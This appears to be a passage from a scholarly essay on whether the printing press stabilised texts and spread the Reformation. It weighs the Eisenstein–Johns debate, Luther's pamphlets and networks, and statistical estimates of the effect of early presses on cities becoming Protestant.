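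Reprinting could also damage a text. A compositor worked from difficult handwriting or somebody else's printed edition, and he had to arrange metal letters in mirror image. Rival printers copied successful illustrations quickly and often badly. Printers commonly reprinted one another's editions, like the ten in the invented example above who each reprint the previous printer's edition. These criticisms mostly reduce the contrast between print and manuscript, but they do not show that scribes could have produced a thousand nearly identical copies of anything.

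### Johns on piracy and trust

Johns, in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), went further and questioned whether fixity was a property of printing at all. His main setting is seventeenth-century London, where the book trade had a guild, the Stationers' Company, and piracy and plagiarism were widespread. Worden explains in *Pens and Heads*, a review of the book, that a customer could not tell whether the author named on a title page would have accepted responsibility for the book's contents.

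The extracts in Whiki's *Johns 1998* show how this trapped authors. A natural philosopher who kept his work private risked having someone else print it, but if he published it himself, he had to submit to the Stationers' customs. Anyone accused of piracy was usually also accused of garbling the text or misrepresenting its author. Readers therefore had to judge a book partly by who had printed and sold it, and whether those people were honest.

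Johns describes the institutions that slowly made such judgements easier. The Stationers kept a register of who had the right to print which work. The Royal Society, founded in London in 1660 to promote experimental science, adapted the idea to record who had made a discovery and when. In another procedure, called perusal, one or two fellows read a new book and reported on it to the rest, who generally trusted their verdict. In Johns's account, the scientific journal and the book review were practical answers to the unreliability of print.

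One of Johns's best examples is the history of printing itself. A Dutch history of 1588 reported that Laurens Coster of Haarlem had invented printing and that a thief had stolen the secret. Its source was an old man who claimed to have been a servant in Coster's house. In the 1660s an English writer, Richard Atkyns, added that the king of England had sent agents to bribe away a Haarlem workman, Frederick Corsellis, who then set up a press in Oxford. This story suited the Crown, because if a king had paid to bring printing to England, then printing was royal property and the monarch could decide who was allowed to print.

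Atkyns said his proof was a manuscript in Lambeth Palace, the Archbishop of Canterbury's London residence. No one could find it, yet scholars kept treating the story as probable for decades. A member of the Corsellis family was buried under a stone praising his famous ancestor. So many English travellers came to see Coster's house that its exasperated owner removed the inscription outside. The theory lost credibility only when a French bibliographer found the Coster episode crossed out in the manuscript of the Dutch history.

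This is good evidence that print did not make a statement trustworthy, but weaker evidence against fixity. Readers of the Dutch history could all have had the same text without knowing whether to believe it, and the document that misled them about Oxford was supposedly a manuscript. According to Kirkus Reviews, Johns also accepted that printing had stabilised texts to a degree. Worden thought Eisenstein had insisted on certainty less than Johns implied.

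Part of the trouble is that "reliable" can mean several things.

| What a reader may want to know | What the press contributes | What depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Do other readers have the same words? | A great deal within one edition | Whether later printers copy it faithfully |
| Will the words survive? | Hundreds of copies at once | Whether owners keep any of them |
| Did the named author write them? | Very little | Honest printers, registers, the author's own protests |
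| Are they true? | Only the chance to compare more texts | Criticism, experiment, the reputation of witnesses |

Eisenstein's argument is strongest in the first two rows and Johns's in the last two. Eisenstein's larger claim depends on all four, because knowledge cannot accumulate if people merely preserve more and more identical copies of false claims.

### The exchange of 2002

Eisenstein and Johns debated each other in the *American Historical Review* in February 2002, with an introduction by Grafton. Eisenstein (2002) opened with *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited*, and Johns (2002) responded with *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*. Eisenstein ended the exchange with a three-page reply, according to the contents listed in Rettberg's *articles i want to read soon about the transition to print*. Williams, whose student paper quotes both main articles, found more agreement between the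 two historians than one might expect.

Eisenstein began by defending the scale of her original task. When she started, she said, everybody agreed that the consequences of printing were important, but nobody would say what they were, and she tried to make a beginning. She called Johns's book "impressive in many respects" but complained that he treated the move from script to print as inconsequential. Johns denied this, saying that the beginning of print culture was among the most important episodes in Western history, and that he wanted to supplement her book and explain print's importance "in a different way".

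Eisenstein's sharpest objection was that Johns skipped hundreds of years and conflated the opening of printing shops across Europe in the fifteenth century with the industrialisation of printing four hundred years later. The complaint has some force. Worden reports Johns's view that, until at least the nineteenth century, books gave readers as many problems as manuscripts had. If so, dependable print arrived with the steam press, or with the laws and publishing firms of its time, and Gutenberg's contribution was much smaller. But to support the comparison with manuscripts, Johns would need evidence that readers in 1400 had problems as serious as those of readers in 1660, and his book is about print.

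Johns's main objection was that Eisenstein took the properties of print for granted without asking where they came from, which he said made her print culture "placeless and timeless". In his book he had argued that printing preserves nothing by itself, but only when people put it "to use in particular ways". The charge of placelessness and timelessness is unfair to her preface, where she named her region and period, but it is a better criticism of her reasoning. She argues that print standardized texts because a press makes many copies, and a press does that anywhere. Johns wanted historians to look at places where printing had very different cultural consequences.

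Johns also argued that newer research on how people read was hard to fit into Eisenstein's approach, and that its shortcomings were "not easily remedied from within". This is hard to reconcile with his promise only to supplement her work. If people achieved fixity through particular institutions, her explanation needs replacing, even if many of her conclusions still hold.

For much of the debate, Eisenstein and Johns were answering different questions. Eisenstein asked how Europe changed after printing arrived, over about two centuries. Johns studied what printers, booksellers and philosophers did, mostly in London, and asked how people there came to trust a book. Widespread piracy in London would not disprove a gradual improvement in the reliability of texts across Europe, and that improvement would not explain why a customer trusted one bookseller but not another. London may also have been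 unusual, since its guild and patents shaped the disputes Johns describes.

Eisenstein and Johns do disagree about the institutions. Eisenstein could count the Royal Society's register and journal as effects of printing, because nobody would have needed them without printing. Johns could reply that printing would not have produced reliable science without them. Both claims can be true, in which case the press and the register are joint causes, like the press and the tolerant town council in the earlier example.

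### Printing that was not books

Both historians wrote mainly about books. The literary scholar Peter Stallybrass argues that this is a mistake, because printers print sheets, and many sheets never became part of a book. The first dated text surviving from Gutenberg's press is an indulgence with blank spaces for a name and a date. Gutenberg interrupted work on his Bible to print 2,000 of them. In 1480 an Augsburg printer made 20,000 certificates of confession, and around 1500 another printer produced 142,950 indulgences for the Spanish monastery of Montserrat.

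Printed forms had to be filled in, and Stallybrass concludes that the most radical effect of printing was to make people write by hand. The Church needed clerks to complete its indulgences, and by 1515 the English government was using printed blanks to collect a tax. This undermines the idea that print simply replaced manuscript. It also complicates a popular objection to Eisenstein, that manuscripts remained common long after Gutenberg, since some of that handwriting existed only because of the press.

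Stallybrass reports that most scholars in the field think Johns finally discredited Eisenstein's thesis, but he defends her on the main point. He believes that printing was even more revolutionary than she claimed, though not chiefly through books. His view is consistent with what Eisenstein wrote in 1968, that the calendars and indulgences from Mainz deserved at least as much attention as the famous Bibles.

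The Augsburg certificates were printed four to a sheet, so the 20,000 took 5,000 sheets, enough for only a hundred copies of a fifty-sheet book. Small jobs used a minor share of the paper that went through the presses but made up a much larger share of most people's contact with print. Stallybrass also cites Britain's first census of production, in which books made up only 14 percent of the value of printed goods, but that census dates from 1907 and is weak evidence about 1500. Forms changed how churches and governments dealt with people, but it is harder to see how filling one in changed anybody's mind.

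### After the debate

Historians of the book have mostly moved towards Johns's view of how print became reliable. In a review of a study by the Cambridge librarian David McKitterick, Johns (2006) described a growing body of research that treats uniform, plentiful and accessible texts as something people achieved with the press, in particular places and over a long time. McKitterick, who knew the surviving books exceptionally well, showed in detail how much they varied. He also thought that speech, manuscript and print continued side by side, and that many effects credited to Gutenberg became fully established only in the centuries up to about 1850.

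That leaves open how large the change was. A 2023 Cambridge University Press chapter, *Introduction*, still likens the invention of new media to a cataclysm for society, but calls the standard story of a "Gutenberg Revolution" a "march-of-progress narrative" that suited Western intellectuals during the Cold War. Few of Eisenstein's critics have tried to replace her account of the whole period. Johns admitted in 2006 that the revisionists had no synthesis to rival hers, and that until somebody wrote one, too many people would rely on their intuitions about what printing does.

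## The Reformation: pamphlets, preachers and princes

The Reformation has the most direct evidence of any change credited to printing, because presses produced large numbers of religious pamphlets in the same years that people began to leave the Catholic Church. Martin Luther, a friar who taught theology at Wittenberg in Saxony, attacked indulgences in 1517. In 1521 Emperor Charles V outlawed him and banned the printing of his books. Cities in the Holy Roman Empire, a collection of mostly German-speaking territories, began adopting his reforms anyway in 1523.

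### The flood of pamphlets

The pamphlets were small, unbound booklets that a pedlar could hide under his clothes. The average pamphlet had 32 pages and cost about a third of a journeyman's daily wage, the same as a hen, according to *Printing, Propaganda, and Martin Luther* (Edwards, 1994).

The standard counts come from Hans-Joachim Köhler, a historian at Tübingen who directed a project to collect every surviving pamphlet. Köhler estimated that presses in the German-speaking lands issued about 10,000 pamphlet editions between 1500 and 1530, nearly three-quarters of them between 1520 and 1526. Average annual output in those seven years was 55 times the average before 1518. Zhao cites Köhler's estimate of about ten million copies for 1518 to 1530. Both totals are extrapolations. The project had collected only about 3,000 pamphlets when Edwards wrote, and the estimate of ten million copies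 assumes an average print run of 1,250. If the average was 1,000, the total would be eight million.

Luther wrote about a fifth of these pamphlets himself. Edwards counted 87 printings of his works in 1518, 275 in 1520 and 390 in 1523. Fewer than half of the 1518 printings were in German, but by 1522 nearly all were, so he was reaching far beyond the scholars who read Latin. From 1518 to 1525, printers issued 1,465 German editions of his works, compared with 807 for the next seventeen leading Evangelicals combined (historians' term for the early supporters of reform).

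The English historian A. G. Dickens called Lutheranism "from the first a child of the printed book", in a passage quoted in the University of Oregon's *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?* Dickens thought that Luther's thirty publications probably sold well over 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520, and Eisenstein repeats the figure. It may be too low, because Edwards's tables list 72 works and 538 printings for those years, which would make more than half a million copies at 1,000 per printing.

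The pamphlets spread mainly because printers in one city copied what had sold in another. Through 1525, Luther's works averaged nearly six reprints for every first edition. Luther said that the Ninety-five Theses "almost raced through all of Germany in fourteen days", and papal theologians in Rome were examining them by January 1518. The University of Oregon's *Reformation Moment* notes that other people translated, printed and distributed the theses without his guidance. Zhao found that by 1530 printers in 63 European cities had published Luther, and that almost half the editions of his pamphlets in Köhler's sample came from places more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg.

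Luther called printing God's "latest and greatest gift" and said it would make true religion known throughout the world. But in 1525 he complained that printers stole from one another and worked so fast that he no longer recognised his own books. Bagchi's *Printing, Propaganda, and Public Opinion* records both remarks. The praise shows how much Luther valued the press, but he was not a neutral judge of its effects because he saw it as part of God's plan.

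In 1979 the German church historian Bernd Moeller summed up the case in the slogan "without printing, no Reformation". Taken literally, this means that printing was necessary. No count of pamphlets can show that, and the Hussites had already sustained a revolt against Rome without printing. The counts are much better evidence that printing made Luther's movement spread faster and more widely, since scribes could hardly have supplied the several hundred thousand copies of his works that came out in 1523 alone. Moeller also did not think that printing explained everything. Von Greyerz writes in *Stadt und Reformation* ("City and Reformation") that Moeller's 1962 book on the self-governing cities of the Empire linked their welcome for Luther's teaching to an older belief that the citizens formed a single community.

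The Reformation also boosted printing. Between 1517 and 1546, publishers in Wittenberg issued at least 2,721 works, or around three million copies. Andrew Pettegree, a historian of the early book trade, describes this new industry as "entirely due to Martin Luther" in a passage from *Brand Luther* reproduced in University of Arizona Libraries' *The Role of Printing in Medieval and Reformation Europe*. Part of the surge in output therefore resulted from the movement it supposedly caused. In *Reformation and the Book*, Pettegree and Hall still say that the printed book "undoubtedly played a crucial role" in Germany, but doubt that assumptions drawn from Germany hold elsewhere.

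Presses had been running for almost seventy years before the Reformation. Kaufmann, in *Die Druckmacher*, a study of how Luther's generation used the press, argues that the great cultural change came only with a second generation of "printing natives", who had learned to use cheap print to promote themselves and defame their opponents.

### What sold and what did not

Surviving pamphlets may exaggerate Luther's lead. Bagchi warns that most of the copies now in libraries are there because somebody chose to keep them, and that collectors favoured famous names. But there is also evidence from the time of what readers wanted. In 1524 Leipzig's city council wrote on behalf of the local printers to its ruler, Duke Georg of Saxony, a staunch Catholic who since 1521 had barred them from printing Evangelical works. The printers said they were in danger of losing "house, home, and all their livelihood",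 because the duke would not let them sell what people wanted, and nobody would take their Catholic stock even as a gift.

The printers' complaint is believable, although they were asking for relief and had a reason to exaggerate. By the end of 1520, Leipzig's printers had produced 156 editions of Luther, more than those of any other city. In the next five years they produced 15, while the number printed in Erfurt, outside the duke's control, rose from 4 to 161.

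Catholics did use the press. Edwards counted 1,763 editions of Catholic polemical works from German-speaking lands between 1518 and 1555. Three in five were in Latin, while more than four in five printings of Luther were in German. Among German-language printings, Luther's works outnumbered those of all the Catholic polemicists combined by about five to one, or by less than two to one counting only his attacks on Catholicism.

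Edwards thinks printing "inherently favored Luther's side of the argument". Many churchmen disapproved of debating doctrine in front of laypeople. A Catholic who did so in a cheap German pamphlet was inviting readers to judge the matter, which was close to conceding Luther's point. This explains well why Catholics held back, but "inherently" goes too far. Duke Georg supported several Catholic authors, and in the 1530s Leipzig and Dresden, both in his lands, produced about half of all Catholic polemic in German. Cologne, a centre of church government with one of the largest printing industries in the Empire, printed its Catholic polemic almost entirely in Latin. The presses in Cologne and Leipzig worked in the same way, but the people who directed and paid for the printing had different ideas about whom to address.

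### Preachers and listeners

Perhaps 5 percent of people in the Empire, and about 30 percent of men in the cities, could read. The Australian historian Robert Scribner therefore looked for other ways ideas could have spread. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Spreading the word*, he found them in images, songs, plays, festivals, and preaching in streets and taverns. On this view, printing was at best a secondary channel. Dickens, despite his remark about the printed book, also mocked historians who believed in "Justification by Print Alone", a play on Luther's doctrine of justification by faith alone.

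Edwards agrees that most people heard the message rather than read it, but he thinks the people they heard it from had usually learned it from print. In 1523 the Strasbourg preacher Mattheus Zell published a book explaining Luther's teachings, and wrote that he had already taught its contents to more than three thousand people. If preachers like Zell learned from pamphlets, a single copy could reach a large congregation. Scribner's own research suggests that many preachers were well able to learn this way, since about three-quarters of the 176 Protestant preachers in Germany whose lives he studied had been to university.

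So Scribner and Edwards may both be right, since preachers and pamphlets may have depended on each other. The remaining disagreement is whether preachers could have learned the new ideas without pamphlets.

There is less evidence of ordinary people sharing pamphlets among themselves. Someone does seem to have preached from books in Basel's taverns. In *Karsthans*, a popular dialogue, a peasant talks of having his son read to him, but learned authors often wrote such works and wanted people to behave that way. Pettegree doubts that reading aloud was common, because literate and illiterate people kept their social distance. He describes a baker in Ghent, Lieven de Zomere, who claimed to own many books by Luther but had a local cleric read one to him. Pettegree suggests that people like de Zomere bought pamphlets to share in the excitement of forbidden ideas. Bagchi's explanation is that the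 baker could read Dutch but not Latin.

Edwards suspects that more people could read than is usually estimated. He estimates that Luther, the other Evangelicals and their Catholic opponents produced about six million copies over roughly three decades, or one for every two people in the Empire and twenty for every reader. Twenty seems to be a slip, because with twelve million people and 5 percent literacy there would be ten. Ten pamphlets in thirty years is not many for someone who likes reading, so that output is compatible with low literacy.

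It is even harder to know what readers made of the pamphlets. Edwards tried to work out what somebody in Strasbourg, one of the Empire's largest printing centres, could have learned about Luther from the local presses. Until mid-1520 these presses printed almost nothing by him except sermons and devotional works on subjects such as marriage, confession and prayer, so readers first encountered him as an earnest pastor and only later as an enemy of the pope. Other authors then published defences of Luther that disagreed about what he taught, and Edwards concludes that his early support in the Strasbourg press rested largely on a misunderstanding.

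This suggests an important effect on belief, because people may have come to trust Luther before they knew what he would ask them to reject. But Edwards infers this from what printers chose to sell and what other authors wrote. Most readers left no account of what they thought.

### Luther's letters, visits and students

Edwards argues that even the movement's local leaders mostly knew Luther through print, since few had met him or exchanged letters with him. *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations* (Becker, Hsiao and colleagues, 2020) examines how much those personal contacts mattered, using 300 cities in the Empire and excluding Wittenberg and Erfurt, where Luther had lived. About 19 percent of the 300 were Protestant by 1530.

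For each city they recorded whether Luther had written to anyone there, whether he had visited, and whether any of its young men had enrolled at Wittenberg between 1517 and 1522. The letters came from the modern edition of his works, the visits from a calendar of his known activities, and the students from the university's enrolment book. They counted only contacts before 1523, when the first cities formally adopted reform, so that a city's conversion could not have caused the contact.

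| Contact with Luther before 1523 | Protestant by 1530, cities with contact | Protestant by 1530, cities without | Raw gap | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He sent a letter | 46% | 17% | 29 points | 13.6 points |
| He visited | 50% | 16% | 34 points | 18.6 points |
| Students went to Wittenberg, 1517–22 | 38% | 7% | 31 points | 9.7 points |
| Any of these | 36% | 6% | 30 points | 12.4 points |

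idw's *Luther's network of relationships was crucial to the early spread*, a press release about the study, gives only the raw percentages and treats them as evidence of Luther's influence. They are not estimates of it. Suppose that students had no influence at all, and that half of the cities already sympathetic to reform became Protestant while none of the others did. Suppose too that sympathetic cities were more likely to send their sons to Wittenberg, so that they made up 76 percent of the cities that sent students and 14 percent of the rest. Then 38 percent of the first group and 7 percent of the second would have become Protestant, exactly as the table shows, although the students had changed nothing.

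The last column comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between cities, including population, distance from Wittenberg, access to trade, whether the city governed itself, and whether it had a university or a bishop. The adjustment removes between 45 and 69 percent of each raw gap. The remaining gaps are uncertain. For the effect of sending students, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 18 percentage points.

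The model also controls for whether a city had a press by 1500 and whether its printers had published anything by Luther. Contact with Luther is still associated with adoption after these adjustments, so local presses cannot account for the whole pattern. But the article does not report how much difference a press made in the same model, so we cannot conclude from it that letters and students mattered more than printing. The model also does not fully control for pamphlets, because merchants carried them to towns that had no press.

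When Becker and colleagues counted only students who enrolled at Wittenberg between 1512 and 1516, before Luther's protest, they found no effect on whether the students' home towns became Protestant. If the result for later students merely reflected wealth or closeness to Wittenberg, the earlier students should have shown it too. That makes Luther's influence more plausible. However, families that sent sons to Wittenberg after 1517 knew it was Luther's university, so they may already have sympathized with him.

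They also simulated the spread of reform among 328 cities, 68 of which had actually become Protestant by 1530. Every run began with Wittenberg and six nearby cities already converted. In one version, reform could travel only along trade routes, and a city converted once two of its neighbours had. Reform never spread beyond the first seven cities. In another, reform could travel only through Luther's contacts, and the simulation matched the real total only if each city he had contact with had a 56 percent chance of converting. That is too high, because only 36 percent of those cities converted. When reform could travel through both trade routes and Luther's contacts, a 32 percent chance was enough to match the total.

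The simulation shows that a few scattered converts could have set off a much larger movement through their neighbours. The model leaves out printing, so this result is not evidence about printing's effect. A 32 percent chance is much larger than the 12 percentage points that the adjusted comparison attributes to contact with Luther. With a 10 percent chance, the same simulation produces only 26 Protestant cities. Becker and colleagues accept that the simulations support a causal interpretation but do not prove it.

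A follow-up study, *Competing social influence in contested diffusion* (Becker, Pfaff and colleagues, 2023), adds the contacts of Desiderius Erasmus, the most famous scholar of the day, who wanted to keep the Church united. Luther's network is strongly associated with the spread of the Reformation and Erasmus's with its suppression. Both studies provide evidence about where reform succeeded, but they cannot show what would have happened without pamphlets, because every city they cover was in a world that had them.

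### Councils and princes

A city became Protestant when its rulers changed the law. Becker and colleagues compare Konstanz and Überlingen, whose rulers chose differently. The two cities lie eight miles apart across Lake Constance, about 400 miles from Wittenberg. Both governed themselves and had three or four thousand inhabitants, and neither had a press in 1500. Konstanz sent five students to Wittenberg after 1517, and Überlingen sent none. One of the five, Thomas Blarer, took part in the public burning of the pope's decree against Luther. He came home in 1523, joined a circle of reformers and won a seat on the city council in 1525. Two years later Konstanz adopted the Reformation and drove out its bishop. Überlingen arrested visiting Lutheran preachers and stayed Catholic.

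Überlingen had also publicly burned Luther's works in 1521, so his writings had reached the city. The two cities differed in how their leading citizens responded to them. The researchers picked this pair as an illustration, but one pair can't prove a general rule, and Konstanz may have converted for local reasons. Becker and colleagues think that having a bishop should have made the city less likely to convert, but many townspeople in this period resented the clergy's privileges, and in Konstanz they could direct that resentment at a resident bishop.

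Princes seldom forced cities to reform before 1530, when a Protestant alliance presented its creed to the emperor at Augsburg. But princes could already prevent reform. Antwerp, Amsterdam and Utrecht had contacts with Luther, and Antwerp and Amsterdam were busy trading centres where news arrived early. The region's Habsburg rulers had magistrates censor Lutheran books and arrest preachers, some of whom were executed. None of the three cities adopted the early Reformation.

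Duke Georg's lands provide similar evidence. For almost two decades the duke kept Evangelical works off the presses of Leipzig and promoted Catholic ones in German. Despite these efforts, his principality became Protestant when he died in 1539, though Evangelical books from elsewhere may have been winning readers there for years.

Print could spread the ideas of reform to a city council and lead angry citizens to confront it, but it could not protect the council from an army. After the Protestant side lost a war against the emperor in the 1540s, Konstanz lost its independence and the Habsburgs forcibly restored Catholicism. A table of cities by religion would show Konstanz changing from Catholic to Protestant and back in about twenty years. The change back is almost no evidence of what its people believed, and the first change may not be much better evidence.

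## The Reformation: statistical estimates of the effect of a printing press

Several economists have tried to measure how much having a printing press changed a city's chance of becoming Protestant. Rubin's estimates, the best known, range from no effect to 52 percentage points. Most of that range comes from the choice of statistical method.

### Comparing similar cities

Rubin's 2012 draft covers 756 cities in Central and Western Europe, 178 of which had a press by 1500. He recorded whether each city was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. A simple comparison does not support the idea that printing helped the Reformation. In 1600, 29.8 percent of the cities with a press were Protestant, against 35.1 percent of the others. If presses made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

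But printers had mostly settled in large cities, and large cities were less likely to become Protestant.

| Population in 1500 | Protestant by 1600, cities with a press | Protestant by 1600, cities without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 24.8% of 105 | 16.5% of 91 | +8.3 points |
| Under 10,000 | 37.0% of 73 | 38.6% of 487 | −1.6 points |
| All cities | 29.8% of 178 | 35.1% of 578 | −5.3 points |

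The bottom row largely compares big cities with small ones. A fairer method, which statisticians call controlling for size, is to compare big cities with big ones and small cities with small ones, and then average the two gaps, weighted by the number of cities in each group. Cities with a press are then about one point ahead instead of five points behind.

Anyone can do this by hand for one characteristic, but a researcher who wanted to match cities on ten would soon run out of matches. Regression solves the problem by fitting an equation to all the cities at once. Rubin's equation is:

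*Chance of being Protestant = Φ(a + b × press + c × other characteristics)*

"Press" is 1 for a city that had a printing press by 1500 and 0 otherwise. The curve Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A computer finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the records. The value of b then gives the difference associated with a press among cities alike in every other characteristic in the equation.

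Rubin's first regression, which has no controls, estimates that cities with a press were 20.5 percentage points less likely to be Protestant by 1600. He describes this as a strong negative correlation, but the actual gap is the 5.3 points shown in the table. He left the constant term out of this regression, which therefore assumes that exactly half of the cities without a press were Protestant. His later regressions include the constant.

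He then added controls in groups. The table shows the estimated effect of a press in percentage points, with an asterisk where the 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero.

| Characteristics held equal | 1530 | 1560 | 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population and self-government | 3.2 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Also universities, bishops and type of ruler | 4.3 | 8.6 | 14.9* |
| Also trade links and waterways | 5.1 | 8.7 | 11.2* |
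| Also region, and distance from Wittenberg and Zürich | 0.1 | 9.4* | 11.0* |

Zürich is on the list because Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement there. The last row covers only 200 to 361 cities, depending on the date, because a region where every city had the same religion cannot help explain why some cities changed and others did not. This excludes Italy, Spain, England and Scandinavia, so the estimates mainly concern the Holy Roman Empire and its neighbours.

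Most of the pamphlets appeared in the early 1520s, so a local press should have made the biggest difference by 1530, but Rubin found no effect for that year. He calls this "the opposite of what is expected". But the estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from about −18 to +18 points, so it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

### Distance from Mainz as an instrument

Controls help only with measured characteristics, and there are no usable figures for literacy in each city before printing arrived. Literate cities probably attracted printers. Many literate people were clergy, so those cities may also have been more attached to the Church. If so, the comparison would hide a real effect of the press.

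To get around this problem, Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. The people who knew how to cast type came from the Mainz workshops, so a city near Mainz was more likely to get a press, regardless of its residents' views of the pope. Dittmar had used the same instrument in 2011 to argue that cities with an early press grew faster in the sixteenth century.

Suppose there are 100 towns near Mainz and 100 far away, alike in every other respect. Sixty of the near towns and 40 of the far ones have a press. Later, 46 of the near towns and 40 of the far ones become Protestant. The near group therefore has 20 more towns with presses and 6 more Protestant towns. If distance affects religion only through presses, the 20 extra presses must account for the 6 extra Protestant towns, so a press raises a town's chance of becoming Protestant by 6/20, or 30 percentage points.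 This calculation compares near towns with far ones, rather than towns that have presses with towns that don't, so it doesn't matter if printers preferred literate towns.

The exclusion condition is the assumption that distance from Mainz affected religion only through presses. Suppose instead that three of the six extra towns converted because merchants near Mainz carried more news. The true effect of a press is then 3/20, or 15 points, half the original answer. No statistical test can prove that the condition holds, because it concerns influences that nobody has measured, so a researcher has to argue for it from history.

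Rubin applied the same logic with all his controls, using two equations:

*Press = a + b × log distance from Mainz + c × other characteristics + error*

*Chance of being Protestant = Φ(d + e × predicted press + f × other characteristics + error)*

He used the first equation to predict each city's chance of having a press. In the second equation, he used that prediction in place of whether the city actually had a press, so that e reflects only the differences in printing that came from distance. Because he took the logarithm of distance, each doubling counts equally, whether from 50 miles to 100 or from 200 to 400.

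Each doubling of the distance from Mainz lowered a city's chance of having a press by about 12 or 13 percentage points. The estimated effects of a press on religion became far larger. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from Rubin's standard errors.

| Method | 1530 | 1560 | 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls only | 0.1 (−18 to 18) | 9.4 (0 to 19) | 11.0 (5 to 17) |
| Controls and distance from Mainz | 52.1 (33 to 71) | 43.6 (19 to 68) | 28.7 (1 to 56) |

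Rubin concludes that early presses mattered most when the Reformation began and less later, as more cities acquired presses and politics became more important.

### Why the estimate rose so much

For 1530, the two confidence intervals do not overlap. Rubin attributes the increase to the Church, which was one of the printers' best early customers. In his equation for presses, having a bishop raised a city's chance of a press by 18 to 28 percentage points, and having a university raised it by 37 to 43. He thinks these cities, where the Church was strong, were slower to convert. An ordinary comparison would therefore make presses look less favourable to reform than they were.

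This could explain a moderate increase, but it is hard to believe that it explains 52 points. Rubin had already controlled for bishops and universities, so the hidden bias would have to come from some other Church influence, one strong enough to cancel out a very large effect of printing.

Another possibility is that the two methods measure the effect in different cities. Using distance from Mainz as an instrument measures the effect of a press only in cities where that distance determined whether there was one. Cologne would surely have attracted a printer at any distance. Rubin notes that being close to Mainz mattered most for small towns. A single printer might have transformed the supply of pamphlets in a small town, so 52 points could be about right there and much too high for a large city.

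Or the exclusion condition may be false. Even a small violation would change the estimates a lot, because the method divides one small difference by another. Rubin's estimates imply that each doubling of distance from Mainz lowered a city's chance of being Protestant by about 6.5 points in 1530 and by less than 4 points in 1600. To estimate the effect of a press, the method essentially divides those numbers by about 0.13, which makes them seven or eight times larger. If distance lowered the chance by just three points per doubling for some reason other than printing, the estimate would fall from 52 points to 28 for 1530, and from 29 points to 6 for 1600.

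The instrument is also fairly weak. Economists use a number called the F-statistic to measure how well an instrument predicts the supposed cause, and for years they accepted anything above 10. Rubin's values run from 11 to 14. Zhao cites more recent work that sets the threshold at 100. With a weak instrument, the usual confidence intervals can be too narrow.

Rubin's own checks make the result for 1600 look especially fragile. He tested whether the data show a need for an instrument. They clearly do for 1530 and 1560, but not for 1600, so for that date there is no strong statistical reason to prefer 28.7 points to 11.0. He also tried a bivariate probit, which treats having a press and being Protestant as yes-or-no outcomes and estimates both equations together. This arguably suits the data better, since a city either had a press or did not. The results were generally weaker, and the estimate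 for 1600 became negative, though not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The figures also changed a lot between versions of the paper. In a preliminary January 2011 draft, Rubin looked mainly at the Holy Roman Empire and estimated the effect by 1560 at 8.8 points without the instrument and 19.5 with it, using a bivariate probit. Those results weakened substantially when he included the rest of Europe. Sixteen months later, his main estimate for 1560 was 43.6. Economists often change their data and methods after criticism, and doing so isn't improper, but the changes suggest that the real uncertainty is larger than any one version's confidence intervals.

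Rubin's 2014 article puts the effect of an early press by 1600 at 29 points "at minimum", presumably meaning the lowest of several central estimates. In the 2012 draft, the confidence interval around an almost identical figure had a lower bound of 1 point.

### Would another city have done as well as Mainz?

Nearby places tend to resemble each other in religion, dialect, wealth and much else. This pattern, called spatial autocorrelation, can make two unrelated variables look connected. By 1600, most of northern Germany was Protestant and much of the south was Catholic, so distance from almost any fixed point will show some relationship with religion, whether or not anything important happened there.

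Zhao's 2023 draft criticises studies that rely on distance from Mainz or Wittenberg. Her first objection is that more than 120 cities in twelve present-day countries had presses by 1480, so she sees no reason why distance from Mainz should still have mattered in 1500. This isn't decisive, because an early press in Rome or Venice doesn't show that a small town far from Mainz was as likely to get a printer as a small town nearby. In Rubin's data, cities closer to Mainz had presses more often.

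Her statistical objection is more serious. The economist Davide Cantoni had found that German cities closer to Wittenberg were more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Zhao repeated his analysis 25 times, each time replacing Wittenberg with another place. Distance from 24 of the 25 substitutes also predicted Protestantism, although one of those results was significant only by the loosest of the usual standards. The 24 included Rome and Vienna, the seat of the Catholic Habsburgs. On a common scale, closeness to Rome appeared to promote Protestantism more than three times as strongly as closeness to Wittenberg.

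Part of the problem is that Cantoni's equation also includes latitude and longitude, which together determine a city's distance from any point. It is therefore unclear what a separate effect of distance could mean. Zhao left out longitude and got similar results.

She ran this test on distance from Wittenberg as a predictor of Protestantism, not on distance from Mainz as a predictor of presses. Her test shows that this kind of variable can mislead, but not that it misled Rubin. A direct test would rerun both of Rubin's equations, replacing distance from Mainz with distance from another city, such as Vienna. If the estimated effect of printing were still large, his result would be seriously in doubt.

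Zhao did something similar for another well-known study, in which Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann used distance from Wittenberg to estimate how Protestantism affected literacy in nineteenth-century Prussia. Using distance from Wittenberg, a wholly Protestant county would have a literacy rate 19 percentage points higher than a wholly Catholic one, but using distance from Rome, it would be 12 points lower. Both distances are strong enough instruments by the older standard, so we can't choose between the estimates on statistical grounds alone.

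To find out how common the problem is, Zhao simulated a country with 1,000 randomly scattered places. In each of 100,000 trials, a place's chance of adopting a new religion depended only on its distance from one random point. She then tested whether distance from a different random point seemed to affect adoption. The relationship was statistically significant in 94 percent of trials.

That figure exaggerates the danger for real studies. Her regressions had no controls, and her imaginary country had no random variation or local peculiarities, so even a weak correlation was easy to detect. When she added distance from the true centre to the equation, distance from the false centre was no longer significant. Real data would not give such a clean result, but this shows that the right controls can help a great deal.

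Rubin controlled for each city's region and its distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, the centres of the two reform movements. A prince could decide the religion of every city he ruled, so Rubin did not count cities in the same territory as independent evidence. He also checked whether a city's distance from Mainz was related to having a bishop, governing itself, being on a waterway, belonging to the Hanseatic League of trading cities or growing quickly in the fifteenth century. He found no clear relationship with any of these.

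These precautions answer the simplest version of Zhao's criticism. They are less effective if the Reformation spread from many places at once, as it probably did, with councils and princes all over the Empire making their own decisions. When Zhao gave her imaginary country 50 centres, distance from a random point was still significant in 68 percent of trials, though these trials also lacked controls.

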